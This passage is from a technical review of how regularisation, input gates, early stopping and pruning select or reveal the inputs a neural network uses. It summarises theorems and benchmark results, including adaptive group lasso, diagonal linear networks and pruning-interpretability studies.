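Adaptive group lasso corrects this with a second stage. After a first round of training has produced column lengths ‖ŵⱼ‖, the network is trained again with the penalty

ζ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖ŵⱼ‖^γ,

where ζ sets the overall strength and γ is a positive number, often 2. Inputs with small first-stage columns now face a much larger penalty. In the example with z3, the multipliers are about 1.4 for z1 and z2 and 196 for z3. With ζ also at 0.1, the second stage sets z3's weight to exactly zero, and the two useful weights recover slightly, to 0.864.

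Dinh and Ho proved that this procedure is selection-consistent, first for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output. Their first theorem assumes that such a network generated the data, with Gaussian noise added, and that the trained network has the same number of hidden units. The generating network must also be irreducible, meaning that no hidden unit is idle and no two are copies or mirror images of each other. Under these conditions, networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units, so they all have the same empty columns and the set of relevant inputs is well defined.

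Their second theorem covers deep networks and lets the trained network be larger than necessary. It requires analytic activation functions, a class of smooth functions that includes tanh but not ReLU. The network's size must stay fixed as the data grow, so the theorem does not cover problems with far more inputs than examples, such as gene studies. Every combination of input values in the domain must also be possible, which rules out inputs that exactly copy another input and inputs that never vary, such as the blank border pixels in MNIST.

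Because every combination of inputs can occur and the network is analytic, a network with the lowest possible error must compute the true function everywhere, so it cannot have an empty column for a relevant input. Emptying the columns of the irrelevant inputs leaves such a network's error unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the first stage pushes those columns towards zero as the data grow. The second stage is needed because the first may never make them exactly zero. If an irrelevant column still had length ℓ after the second stage, deleting it would raise the training error by at most a constant times ℓ but lower the penalty by ζℓ/‖ŵⱼ‖^γ. With enough data, ‖ŵⱼ‖ becomes so small that the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise, so the column must already be empty.

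Both theorems describe the weights that give the lowest penalised error overall, which gradient descent may not find. In 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 examples, with 10 relevant inputs out of 50, the two-stage method found exactly the right set 63 times. Dinh and Ho report that its mistakes came mostly from shrinking the weights on relevant inputs too much. Plain group lasso kept every relevant input in all but one run but failed to drop the irrelevant ones, so it never found the right set. When Dinh and Ho added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 predictors in a dataset of Boston house prices, plain group lasso again had trouble separating the noise from the real predictors.

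In 2020 it was an open question whether plain group lasso is selection-consistent for neural networks, and it seems to remain open. *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same two stages to choose hidden units. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee without an adaptive stage. Its method, DeepIn, multiplies the inputs by an extra square matrix B before they enter the network. It applies group lasso to the rows and columns of B, and an L1 penalty to the network's other weights. A column of zeros in B removes the corresponding input. The paper's theorem, unlike Dinh and Ho's, allows the number of inputs to grow almost exponentially with the number of examples.

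But one of the theorem's conditions is that, after fitting, every superfluous part of the network has weights that are either zero or incur a penalty above a certain bound. This excludes the small leftover columns that make plain group lasso fail in the simulations, so it removes much of the difficulty by assumption. Tan and colleagues also define consistency as finding the right number of inputs, which is weaker than finding the right ones. In practice, they choose cut-offs and set rows and columns below them to zero.

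### Gates on the inputs

Automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method that David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, applies a separate weight-decay strength to each input's weights and estimates that strength from the data. If an input does not help, the estimated strength grows and the input's weights shrink towards zero.

LassoNet adds a direct linear connection from each input to the output and puts an L1 penalty on that connection's weight. It also limits the size of each first-layer weight from an input to a fixed multiple of the size of that input's direct weight. An input can then reach the hidden layers only if its direct connection is active, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks with Theoretical Guarantees*.

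Stochastic gates, as *SAND* (2025) describes them, are smoothed on/off gates like those of Zhang and colleagues, but attached to whole inputs instead of single weights. The penalty depends on the expected number of open gates, not on the size of the weights, so enlarging later weights does not directly reduce it.

The Feature Selection Layer, a simpler version of the same idea, multiplies each input by one trainable weight. In the original design these weights start at 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, and train together with the rest of the network under the penalty λ|Σwⱼ − 1|. This penalty holds the sum near 1, so training can't minimise the penalty by shrinking all the weights at once. But if the weights are non-negative, the penalty is the same however a total of 1 is divided among them, so any concentration on a few inputs has to come from the prediction error.

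Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, adapted the layer to networks that have already been trained. They freeze the network, place the layer in front of it with every weight set to 1, and train only those weights with an ordinary L1 penalty. A ReLU keeps the multipliers from becoming negative. Freezing the network prevents its later weights from growing to compensate as the penalty shrinks the multipliers.

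### Tests with known relevant inputs

Artificial data allow a direct test of these methods, because the experimenter knows which inputs affect the target. Tan and colleagues compared DeepIn with LassoNet, with Luo and Halabi's GCRNet, and with Deep Feature Selection (DFS), which also has a selection layer. GCRNet replaces group lasso with a concave penalty designed to shrink large weight groups less. The table gives average results over 50 repetitions of a task with 200 inputs. The first number in each cell is the share of relevant inputs the method kept, and the second is the share of irrelevant ones it kept.

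| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 68% / 35% | 75% / 45% | 73% / 38% |
| LassoNet | 86% / 21% | 97% / 58% | 82% / 20% |
| GCRNet | 93% / 38% | 96% / 82% | 93% / 47% |
| DeepIn | 96% / 1% | 91% / 9% | 96% / 6% |

All four methods kept most of the relevant inputs, but the three older ones also kept between a fifth and four fifths of the noise inputs. It is therefore more informative when one of them drops an input than when it keeps one. DeepIn was far better at removing noise inputs, though its designers ran the comparison. At a correlation of 0.1, LassoNet and GCRNet both found more of the relevant inputs than DeepIn did.

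The ranking changes with the set-up. Du and colleagues tested methods on tasks with five relevant inputs out of 200 or more. They included their own method, which finds the relevant inputs from a statistical formula without gradient descent. DFS matched it once there were enough examples. LassoNet was nearly perfect when the target was built from simple squares, but in the four more complicated tasks it got much worse as the number of inputs grew. Du and colleagues ran DFS and LassoNet at default settings and suggest that tuning might have helped them. Ordinary linear lasso did worst throughout, as expected for non-linear relationships.

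*Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* includes a test with 100 informative inputs out of 200. With 500 and 1,000 examples, LassoNet and stochastic gates found more of the informative inputs than the other methods did, and linear lasso was again the worst. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) also ranked LassoNet among the three best methods in their benchmark, and the other two do not use neural networks. But they concluded that neural methods were far from reliable when a few inputs act jointly and non-linearly among many irrelevant ones.

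Suwa and colleagues tested both versions of the Feature Selection Layer on two artificial tasks. In an XOR task with 50 inputs, both versions found the two relevant inputs every time. In a task with 30 informative inputs out of 100, the original layer's 30 top-ranked inputs were all informative, compared with 90.6% for the post-hoc version and 96% to 99% for standard attribution methods applied to the same trained network. The post-hoc version was also the least stable. When the training data changed slightly, its lists of the top 30 inputs had an average overlap of 0.76, measured as the number of inputs in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The original layer scored 1.00 and the attribution methods scored between 0.86 and 0.98.

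On a liver cancer dataset with 22,284 gene measurements and only 48 samples, the order reversed. The post-hoc layer's top-100 lists had an overlap of 0.47, against 0.17 for the original layer and at most 0.26 for the others. Even at 0.47, changing a few patients changed about a third of each list. With so few samples, many sets of genes probably predict the disease about equally well.

### How many inputs remain

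Most of these methods require someone to choose the strength of the penalty, and this choice can determine how many inputs the network appears to need. For example, in *Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar*, Alam, Reinhart and Napolitano (2026) trained small networks to detect wooden studs inside the walls of a house from radar echoes. Each echo consists of 655 measurements taken in quick succession, and each measurement is one input. The networks had eight hidden units and a random gate on every weight, with a penalty on the number of open gates.

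| Penalty strength | Inputs left | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 93.5% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 95.5% |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 97.7% |
| 0.00001 | 11 | 98.3% |

None of these numbers is the number of inputs that stud detection requires. The last few inputs add a little accuracy. About 90% of the echoes belong to one class, and always guessing that class would score about 90%, so the single input adds less than the 93.5% suggests. The results also show that strong enough penalties on single weights can disconnect almost every input when the hidden layer is small.

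Alam and colleagues repeated the training 20 times at the strongest of these settings. Every network kept one of two measurements, taken 0.843 and 0.861 billionths of a second into the echo. These measurements are adjacent in the sequence and presumably nearly identical, much like x1 and x3. The choice between them looks arbitrary, but their timing seems meaningful because, according to calculations of the radar wave's path, the reflection comes from a part of the wall where studs alter the structure. When inputs are redundant, it makes more sense to interpret the group that a method selects from than the particular input it keeps.

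In a second task, distinguishing interior from exterior walls, the network selected nearly the same few measurements in 12 training runs. One run missed the measurement at 1.685 billionths of a second and scored 78%, while the others scored between 88% and 91%. The agreement between runs and the loss of accuracy when an input is missing are both useful evidence, which a single run could not have provided.

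### Relevance in the data and use by the network

One objection is that the selection consistency theorems are about which inputs affect the target in the data, while the question is which inputs a given network uses. A network trained without a penalty may depend on noise inputs, and a proof about the data cannot rule that out.

If the penalised network is the one people will use, the objection is much weaker. The guarantee about empty columns applies to that network whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem adds that, with enough data, the remaining inputs are the ones the target depends on. This holds partly because the theorem excludes exact copies. When no input duplicates another, every input that affects the target is needed for the best possible prediction, and a network that predicts perfectly must depend on exactly those inputs. With redundant inputs, these three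 senses of "use" can differ, and the theorem no longer applies.

The theory guarantees much less for a network trained without the penalty. Dinh and Ho prove that if such a network has one hidden layer of exactly the right size, its weights on irrelevant inputs approach zero as the data grow. The network would still depend on those inputs, but their influence would become negligible. A larger network has no such guarantee, because it can contain idle or cancelling hidden units whose incoming weights are arbitrary.

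The objection can still apply to the post-hoc Feature Selection Layer, even though it examines a frozen network directly, because the layer's weights are trained to reduce the prediction error as well as the penalty. If the frozen network has fitted noise in some input, turning that input down can improve the predictions, so the layer may give a low score to an input that strongly influences the output. The layer sometimes improved accuracy, for example from 94.5% to 97.0% on a breast cancer dataset, although the variation between runs was about as large as the gain. Suwa and colleagues also set the highest-ranked inputs to zero in the original network, and its accuracy fell significantly. This ablation test confirms that the network depends on inputs near the top of the ranking, but they would have to ablate those at the bottom too to find out whether the network ignores them.

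## When early stopping separates relevant from irrelevant inputs

Early stopping limits how long training runs and adds no term to the error being minimised, so it can select inputs only through the order in which the network learns them. If the weights on relevant inputs grow much earlier than those on irrelevant inputs, stopping in between leaves a clear gap between the two sets of weights. An ordinary linear network shows no such gap, but the gap is very large in one special kind of network, and there are theorems on when to expect it.

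### A linear network trained from zero

Take a single weight again, with the error ½(w − a)², where a is the value that training would eventually reach. Measure time as the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. With very small steps the weight changes at the rate dw/dt = a − w, so from a start at zero it follows

w(t) = a(1 − e^(−t)).

At time 1 the weight has covered 63% of the distance to a, whatever a is. A useful input with a = 1 then has a weight of 0.632, and a noise input with a = 0.02 has a weight of 0.0126. The ratio of the two weights stays at 50 to 1 throughout training. Stopping early shrinks both weights by the same proportion, as weight decay does, and sets neither to zero.

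*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with weight decay for linear models with any number of inputs. Training proceeds separately along each principal component of the inputs. At time t, the weight along a component with variance s has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of its final value, while weight decay of strength λ shrinks that value to a fraction s/(s + λ). No choice of λ makes the two identical, but λ = 1/t brings them close. With that choice, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the weights under weight decay. Early stopping is also exactly equivalent to a more complicated quadratic penalty, which is strongest on components with little variance and weakens as training continues.

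The speed of learning therefore depends on how much the inputs vary as well as how useful they are. An input recorded in units that give it a variance of 0.01 instead of 1 needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect, yet by time 1 that weight has moved only 1% of the way to its final value. Standardising the inputs fixes this, but not the distortion from correlated inputs.

### The four-input example

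Let x3 again be an exact copy of x1, with the target x1 + x2 + x3. If all the weights start at zero, then w1 = w3 = 1 − e^(−2t), w2 = 1 − e^(−t), and w4 stays at zero. At time 1, x1 and x3 have weights of about 0.865 each and x2 has 0.632. The weights on x1 and x3 grow faster because each input is also correlated with the other's contribution to the target. Ranking the inputs by weight would therefore put these two interchangeable inputs above x2, which has no substitute. The difference shrinks with more training, and by time 5 the weights are 1.000 for x1 and x3 and 0.993 for x2.

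The starting weights matter for much longer. The error has the same slope with respect to w1 and w3, so training always adds the same amount to both and preserves any initial difference between them. If w1 starts at 1 and w3 at −1, they approach 2 and 0, and the network's output stops depending on x3. If the two starting values are swapped, the output stops depending on x1 instead, even though the data are the same.

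Weight decay slowly removes the difference. At λ = 0.1, the difference takes about 7 time units to halve, long after the network has fitted the target. A correlation of 0.99 instead of 1 also makes the difference shrink, with a half-life of about 69 units. Stopping early would preserve nearly all of the difference.

### Networks that learn one input at a time

The best case for early stopping comes from diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own chain of weights with no connections between chains. The overall weight on an input is w = u^N − v^N, where N is the number of layers, training adjusts u and v, and the second term allows w to be negative. These networks compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model but learn them differently.

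With two layers and a positive weight, v can be left out, so w = u². A small change in u changes w by 2u times as much, and the slope of the error with respect to u contains the same factor 2u. The speed of w is therefore proportional to u², which is w itself. With time suitably rescaled,

dw/dt = w(w* − w),

where w* is the value that fits the data best. A tiny weight grows exponentially at the rate w*, then levels off as it approaches w*.

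Suppose every weight starts at 0.000001. A weight with a target of 1 reaches half of it at about time 14. By then, the weight of a noise input whose chance correlation in the training data gives it a target of 0.05 has only doubled, and it doesn't reach half its target until about time 216. At time 20 the two weights are 0.998 and 0.0000027, a ratio of about 370,000 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in the ordinary linear model. The stopping time doesn't have to be precise, because the noise weight is still only about 0.00015 at time 100.

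In the same calculation, the weight on a relevant input whose true weight is 0.05 grows exactly as slowly as the weight on the noise input, so stopping at time 20 or 100 misses that relevant input too. Early stopping here separates strong signals from weak ones, which matches the division between relevant and irrelevant inputs only if every relevant input has a signal well above the noise.

### What the theorems guarantee

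Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, proved that the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights persists in two-layer diagonal networks when the data are noisy, and that there can be far more inputs than examples. The target is a linear function of k of the inputs plus noise, and every u and v starts at the same small value α. At a suitable stopping time, each irrelevant weight is no larger than about √α, and each relevant weight is within roughly the noise level of its true value. When the relevant signals are strong enough, the accuracy matches that of a least-squares fit on the relevant inputs alone.

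*Implicit Sparse Regularization* (Li, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than two layers. For N layers, the bound on irrelevant weights becomes α^(N/4), which equals √α when N = 2. The theorem gives a window of stopping times. The relevant weights have converged by the start of the window, and the irrelevant ones stay within the bound throughout it. If training continues past the window, the network may begin to fit noise.

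The theorem's condition on the starting value makes α^(N/4) at most ε/(p + 1), where p is the number of inputs and ε is a precision chosen beforehand. The irrelevant weights therefore add up to less than ε. None of them has to be exactly zero, so the network may still depend on every irrelevant input in the strict sense, but the combined influence of these inputs is negligible.

The inputs must also be only weakly correlated. Li and colleagues require every pairwise correlation to be below a constant times 1/(kr), where k is the number of relevant inputs and r is the ratio of the largest true weight to the smallest. With five relevant inputs of equal weight, the limit is some fraction of 0.2, and it applies to irrelevant inputs too. The two-layer theorem instead requires every small group of inputs to be nearly uncorrelated, a condition called restricted isometry. This can be less demanding,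 but checking it on a given dataset is computationally intractable, whereas pairwise correlations are easy to compute.

Extra layers lengthen the period during which stopping separates relevant from irrelevant inputs, but training takes much longer. In the example above, with three layers, the relevant weight needs about 297 units of rescaled time to reach one half, and by then the noise weight has grown by only 16% instead of doubling. In simulations with 500 examples, 3,000 inputs and five relevant ones, Li and colleagues recovered the true weights with two, three and five layers. With a larger starting value, α^N = 0.002, the two-layer network failed while the deeper ones still worked. In a separate test they started the weights at 1,000, and the early-stopped network then behaved like one trained with weight decay. So the selection comes from the tiny starting weights and the separate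 chains, not from early stopping alone.

Early stopping is closely linked to the L1 penalty. In the two-layer example, a weight stays near zero until about time 13.8/w* and then rises quickly to w*. Its average from the start of training to time t is therefore about zero before the rise and about w* − 13.8/t after it, which is soft-thresholding with λ = 13.8/t. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proves more generally that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the averaged weights minimise an L1-penalised error, with a penalty that weakens as training time grows. The result is exact under a condition on how the L1 solution changes with the penalty, and approximate otherwise. Of 1,000 small random problems, 76% met the condition.

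### Correlated inputs in diagonal networks

Early stopping does worse than the L1 penalty on the earlier example in which the penalty kept a superfluous input. The target is z1 + z2, and z3 has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. At the start, z3's covariance with the target is 1.2, against 1 for z1 and z2, so its weight grows fastest. If the weights start at 0.000001, the weight on z3 at time 14 is about 0.95, while those on z1 and z2 are about 0.18 each. Longer training leads to the right answer, but slowly, and the weight on z3 is still above 0.04 at time 100. The correlation of 0.6 exceeds 1/(kr), which is 0.5, so the theorem of Li and colleagues does not cover this case.

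Redundant inputs cause the opposite mistake in the four-input example, because the weight on a needed input grows late. The table shows the example's weights for the ordinary linear network, started at zero, and for a two-layer diagonal network, started at 0.000001. Their time scales differ.

| Network and stopping time | x1 | x2 | x3 (copy of x1) | x4 (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, time 1 | 0.865 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0 |
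| Linear, time 5 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Diagonal, time 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| Diagonal, time 20 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000001 |

If training stops at time 10, the diagonal network barely uses x2, although x2 is relevant and no other input can replace it. By time 20, the weights are nearly perfect, and the weight on the noise input is still at its starting value.

The equal split between x1 and x3 again depends on equal starting weights. In a diagonal network the ratio of the two weights never changes, so smaller starting weights don't remove this dependence. If x1 starts at 0.000001 and x3 at 0.000002, they end at 0.67 and 1.33. Berthier claims only that the averaged weights reach the lowest penalised error. When several solutions tie, as they do with exact copies, he expects the outcome to depend on the starting weights.

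### From diagonal to ordinary networks

In an ordinary network the inputs share hidden units, which removes most of the protection against noise inputs. The slope of the error with respect to a first-layer weight has the hidden unit's outgoing weight as a factor, but not the first-layer weight itself. So once a relevant input has enlarged the outgoing weight, the weights from noise inputs into the same unit also grow faster.

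A tiny start is not enough without separate chains, as a network with a single linear hidden unit shows. Suppose its inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and one has a true signal of 1 while another has a spurious signal of 0.05. From a tiny start, the incoming weights soon reach the same 20 to 1 ratio as the signals. They keep that ratio however long training continues, as in the plain linear model. Berthier says that no one yet knows how to describe the corresponding effect in networks more complex than diagonal ones.

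Non-linear networks may do better with other training methods. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), for instance, trains a three-layer ReLU network by adding neurons step by step. On a task in which some inputs determine which of the others matter, the sizes of the learned weights match the inputs that the task depends on. Early stopping cannot explain this selection, because training ran until the training error fell below 0.01.

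Most networks start from larger random weights, and in a wide network these can hide what the network has learned. Suppose a network has four inputs and 10,000 hidden units, first-layer weights that start with a standard deviation of 0.5, and outgoing weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If each weight from a relevant input moves by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the error, the output's response to that input changes by roughly 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a target such as x1 + x2 + x3. This movement lengthens the input's weight group by only about 0.01, from a starting length of about 50. The random starting lengths of two groups typically differ by 0.5, fifty times as much, so ranking the inputs by the length of their weight groups would mostly reproduce their random starting order.

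Weight decay eventually removes the effect of the starting weights. For diagonal networks with large starting weights α and weight decay strength λ, *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) gives the time this takes as 2 log(α)/λ, the same for every weight. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is over 9,000 time units, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If the starting weights are small, the weights become active one after another, those with the largest targets first.

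Choosing when to stop is another obstacle, since the choice normally depends on held-out error. Suppose the four-input example in the diagonal network starts from 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶. After the network has learned x1 and x3, its error stays within 1% of 0.5 from about time 16 to time 22, before the weight on x2 grows rapidly. Under the basic rule that Prechelt describes, a slight random rise in held-out error during that plateau would end training before the network learned x2. Rules that wait longer before stopping reduce this risk, but they can give the network time to learn noise inputs. A single noise input with a spurious signal of 0.05 eventually adds only 0.00125 to the held-out error, which is too little to trigger a stop. A thousand uncorrelated ones would add 1.25, so held-out error protects much better against many noise inputs than against a few.

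### Importance read from weight movement

If the starting weights obscure the result, measuring how the weights move during training can help. In the wide network above, training barely changes the lengths of the relevant weight groups, but it moves them a distance of about 1, which is easy to detect. One score based on this movement multiplies a weight's variance during training by its final size, on the assumption that training moves important weights the most. It fails when an important weight starts at the right value. If x2's weight in the linear example starts at 1, it never moves and scores zero, although the network depends on x2 throughout.

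*Explainability and importance estimate of time series classifier via embedded neural network* (Chan, Šimić and Veas, 2025) places one multiplier on each input, as in the Feature Selection Layer, and starts every multiplier at 1. In one version, the multipliers train along with the network, and their final sizes rank the inputs. In the other, they stay fixed at 1, so they don't affect the network's function or training, and the method records the slope of the error with respect to each multiplier throughout training. One of the scores for each input is the absolute value of the sum of its slopes.

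That score turns out to be closely related to weight size. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to input j's multiplier is Σₖ Wₖⱼ ∂E/∂Wₖⱼ, where E is the error. Under plain gradient descent with small steps and no penalty, this is also the rate at which ½‖wⱼ‖² falls. The sum over the whole of training, with each slope multiplied by the step size, is therefore

½‖wⱼ(start)‖² − ½‖wⱼ(end)‖².

In a linear network that starts from zero, the score is half the squared final weight, so it ranks the inputs by the size of their final weights. With other starting weights, the score can be misleading. A noise input whose weight falls from 1 to 0 gets the same score as a relevant input whose weight rises from 0 to 1, because the absolute value removes the direction of the change.

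Chan and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets and on deliberately simple artificial time series whose informative parts they knew, including sets with one channel of pure noise. They report that the method's rankings agreed with the known answers, with expert knowledge or with an ablation study. In the ablation study, they retrained the network without one channel, or with one channel alone, to test whether the channel was needed or was informative by itself. These results don't establish how much the original network used that channel.

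Weights can also be averaged over training. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization*, a study of diagnosis from brain scans, measures the importance of each of 19,900 inputs by averaging its weight over all training steps. To judge which averages were unusually large, the researchers shuffled the order of the inputs and retrained the network 1,000 times. Repeating the training is better than relying on a single run. But if each shuffle reorders every patient's inputs in the same way, the network can learn just as well from the shuffled inputs. The comparison then shows only whether an input's weight is large relative to other inputs' weights, which can be true even if the input has little influence.

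*Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks* ranks inputs by gradients accumulated while a sparse network trains. In *Neural Network Structure Simplification by Assessing Evolution in Node Weight Magnitude*, Riedel and Segev (2024) count the number of passes through the data for which a node's weights stay within a set tolerance. They found that convolutional networks tended to add influential nodes early in training. This is evidence about the order in which a network learns, but it concerns nodes inside the network rather than inputs, and a node that settles early may combine many inputs.

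Early stopping can also help measure an input's importance without inspecting the weights. Retraining the network without each input in turn shows whether that input is needed, but takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping* reduces the computation by starting from the trained network and stopping the retraining early. Like full retraining, this tests whether an input is needed for accurate prediction, not whether the original network depends on it.

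## The view that these methods serve efficiency and generalisation, not explanation

People who use pruning, early stopping or regularisation usually judge the resulting network by its size and error. Those who doubt that these methods serve explanation argue that many different networks reach a low error, and only some of them work in a way that a person could follow. The methods do not favour those networks, so on this view a pruned network would be easier to understand only by luck. It could even be harder to understand, because if a tenth of the weights have to do what all of them did before, each may serve several purposes.

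On this view, having fewer weights does not make the rest of the network any easier to understand. This is consistent with the proof that a network cannot use an input whose weight group has been deleted. Researchers have tested the view on single hidden units, attribution maps and circuits (small sets of internal parts that are enough to produce one behaviour). Of these, only attribution maps score the inputs directly.

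### Single units in pruned image classifiers

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 20% of its weights at a time, each time resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retraining the network. They counted the hidden units that respond to one recognisable concept, such as a colour, texture or object. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap between the image regions where it was most active and regions that people had labelled exceeded 5% of their combined area.

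Accuracy and the number of interpretable units both held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined. If surplus weights had been hiding a simpler network, removing them should have increased the number of interpretable units, but it did not. Frankle and Bau conclude that weights which are unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability. Pruning can therefore make a network smaller without making it easier to understand.

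The number of interpretable units stayed steady, but many individual units changed. After pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept. Only about 56% of the originally interpretable units had therefore kept their concept. Resetting the weights gives a network unusual freedom to learn new units, so gentler retraining might preserve more of the original ones. Either way, the study has little bearing on which inputs a network uses. A unit that recognises dogs responds to whichever pixels show the dog, and the number of interpretable units could be the same whether the network used the whole image or only the middle of it.

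von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned an older classifier, GoogLeNet, in three ways: by single weights, by the output channels of each layer, and by the input channels of each layer. They describe the third method as pruning input weights, which sounds like input selection. But these are the inputs to layers throughout the network, and most of them carry internal signals instead of pixel values.

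They used an automated score that estimates how easily an observer could predict which images will activate a unit, after seeing other images that do. The score's correlation with the share of weights pruned was 0.092, which they treat as no relationship. This is weak evidence, because the score seems to change little when a network is damaged. Networks they pruned without retraining could still score highly, even with accuracy as low as 0.1%, the rate for guessing among a thousand classes. A unit that responds to one colour is easy to predict even if the network's answers are worthless.

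The accuracy results fit the opposing view better. GoogLeNet reached 72.3% accuracy with 60% of its parameters removed and some retraining. An unpruned copy reached 72.1% after 50 more passes through the data, so pruning itself added at most 0.2 percentage points. Von Rad and Seuffert report this comparison for accuracy but not for the interpretability score.

### Attribution maps after light and heavy pruning

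In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable evidence for pruning. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on photographs in ten classes and removed between 10% and 70% of its weights, again resetting and retraining the rest. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout.

Suwal and colleagues made attribution maps in two ways. Vanilla gradients score each pixel by its gradient at the image itself. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a reference image, often a blank one, to the real image. They tested whether a map was faithful by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how quickly accuracy fell.

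Light pruning made both kinds of map more concentrated on a few pixels, most of all at about 10% pruning for vanilla gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. The vanilla gradient maps were most faithful at 20%. The integrated gradients maps were hardly more faithful at 20% than before pruning, and were most faithful at 50% to 70%. So the paper's summary, that light to moderate pruning helps and heavy pruning harms, does not hold for every measure.

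Suwal and colleagues saw the harm from heavy pruning when they looked at the maps and at the image patterns that mattered most for one class, parachutes. The maps became noisier from about 50% pruning. The patterns were mainly bright canopies against the sky in the unpruned network, but from 30% pruning they increasingly included unrelated textures and water, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. This evidence about the patterns is suggestive, but it covers only one class and was judged by eye.

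Removing pixels is a kind of ablation test, so the faithfulness results do concern inputs. They show that the maps rank pixels better for the pruned network than for the original, but this could be due to the maps as much as to the network. A more concentrated map also does not mean that the network depends on fewer pixels, because pixels with low scores may still affect its output. Suwal and colleagues do not describe an unpruned network that went through the same reset and retraining, so pruning may not have caused the improvement.

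### A dense control with the same further training

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran the most thorough test, mainly on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and processes them through 12 blocks of layers. Zhang mostly used a pruning method called Wanda, which ranks each weight by its absolute size multiplied by the size of the signals it receives. Zhang then trained the pruned networks for two more passes through the training data, and did the same with a dense (unpruned) network as a control.

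A control is needed even to measure how pruning affects accuracy. The original network scored 83.7%, and further training without pruning lowered this to 81.6%. The network with 70% of its weights pruned scored 80.4%, so pruning accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.3 points lost. With 90% pruned, accuracy was 61.5%.

| Measure | Original | Dense control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
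| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well single neurons separate a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well learned internal features do so | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Size of a class circuit, % of nodes | 15.0 | 0.24 points above original | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Attribution map's gain over random deletion | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap measures how cleanly the weights divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang split each block's units into 12 groups, measured how much connection strength crossed between groups, and compared this with copies of the network whose weights had been shuffled. The gap doubled at 70% pruning. But when the shuffled copies kept the zeros in the same places, the gap was only 0.33. Most of the added structure therefore lies in which weights were removed,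 not in the sizes of those that remain.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance, neurons' ability to separate a class was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 after further training without pruning, and 0.791 after 70% pruning. Pruning therefore seems to have recovered part of the loss from further training, although comparing the pruned network only with the original would suggest that pruning did harm. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning had the opposite effect. Across the neuron, internal-feature and attribution measures, further training alone had at least as large an effect as 70% pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons. Any study that compares a pruned, retrained network only with the original could therefore be measuring the effect of retraining.

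Zhang's class circuits are the most direct test of whether decisions become simpler. The network has 74,160 nodes, each an internal signal such as the output of one hidden unit. A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the network's yes-or-no decision about one class when every other node is fixed at its average value. Zhang searched for these circuits by learning which nodes to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. To compare networks fairly, Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they all matched their own networks' decisions equally well.

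The circuits in the four networks pruned with Wanda were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points (about 420 to 620 nodes) larger than those in the original network. Further training without pruning added 0.24 points, and when directly compared with this control, the 70%-pruned network had circuits another 0.58 points larger. Even the original network's circuits averaged about 11,000 nodes, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

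Pruning shrinks the circuits much more when they are measured in weights instead of nodes, but only because it removes weights from the whole network. The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights as the original circuits at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, close to the 30% and 10% of weights that survived across the network. The circuits' share of the network's weights rose slightly, from 22.8% before pruning to 24.2% at 70% pruning and 24.9% at 90%.

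The circuits do seem to contain weights that matter for their class. In a separate test, Zhang removed 70% of the weights with no retraining, then restored those in one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted probabilities, measured on a log scale, while restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on the American alligator from 92% to 48%, and restoring that class's circuit brought it back to 92%.

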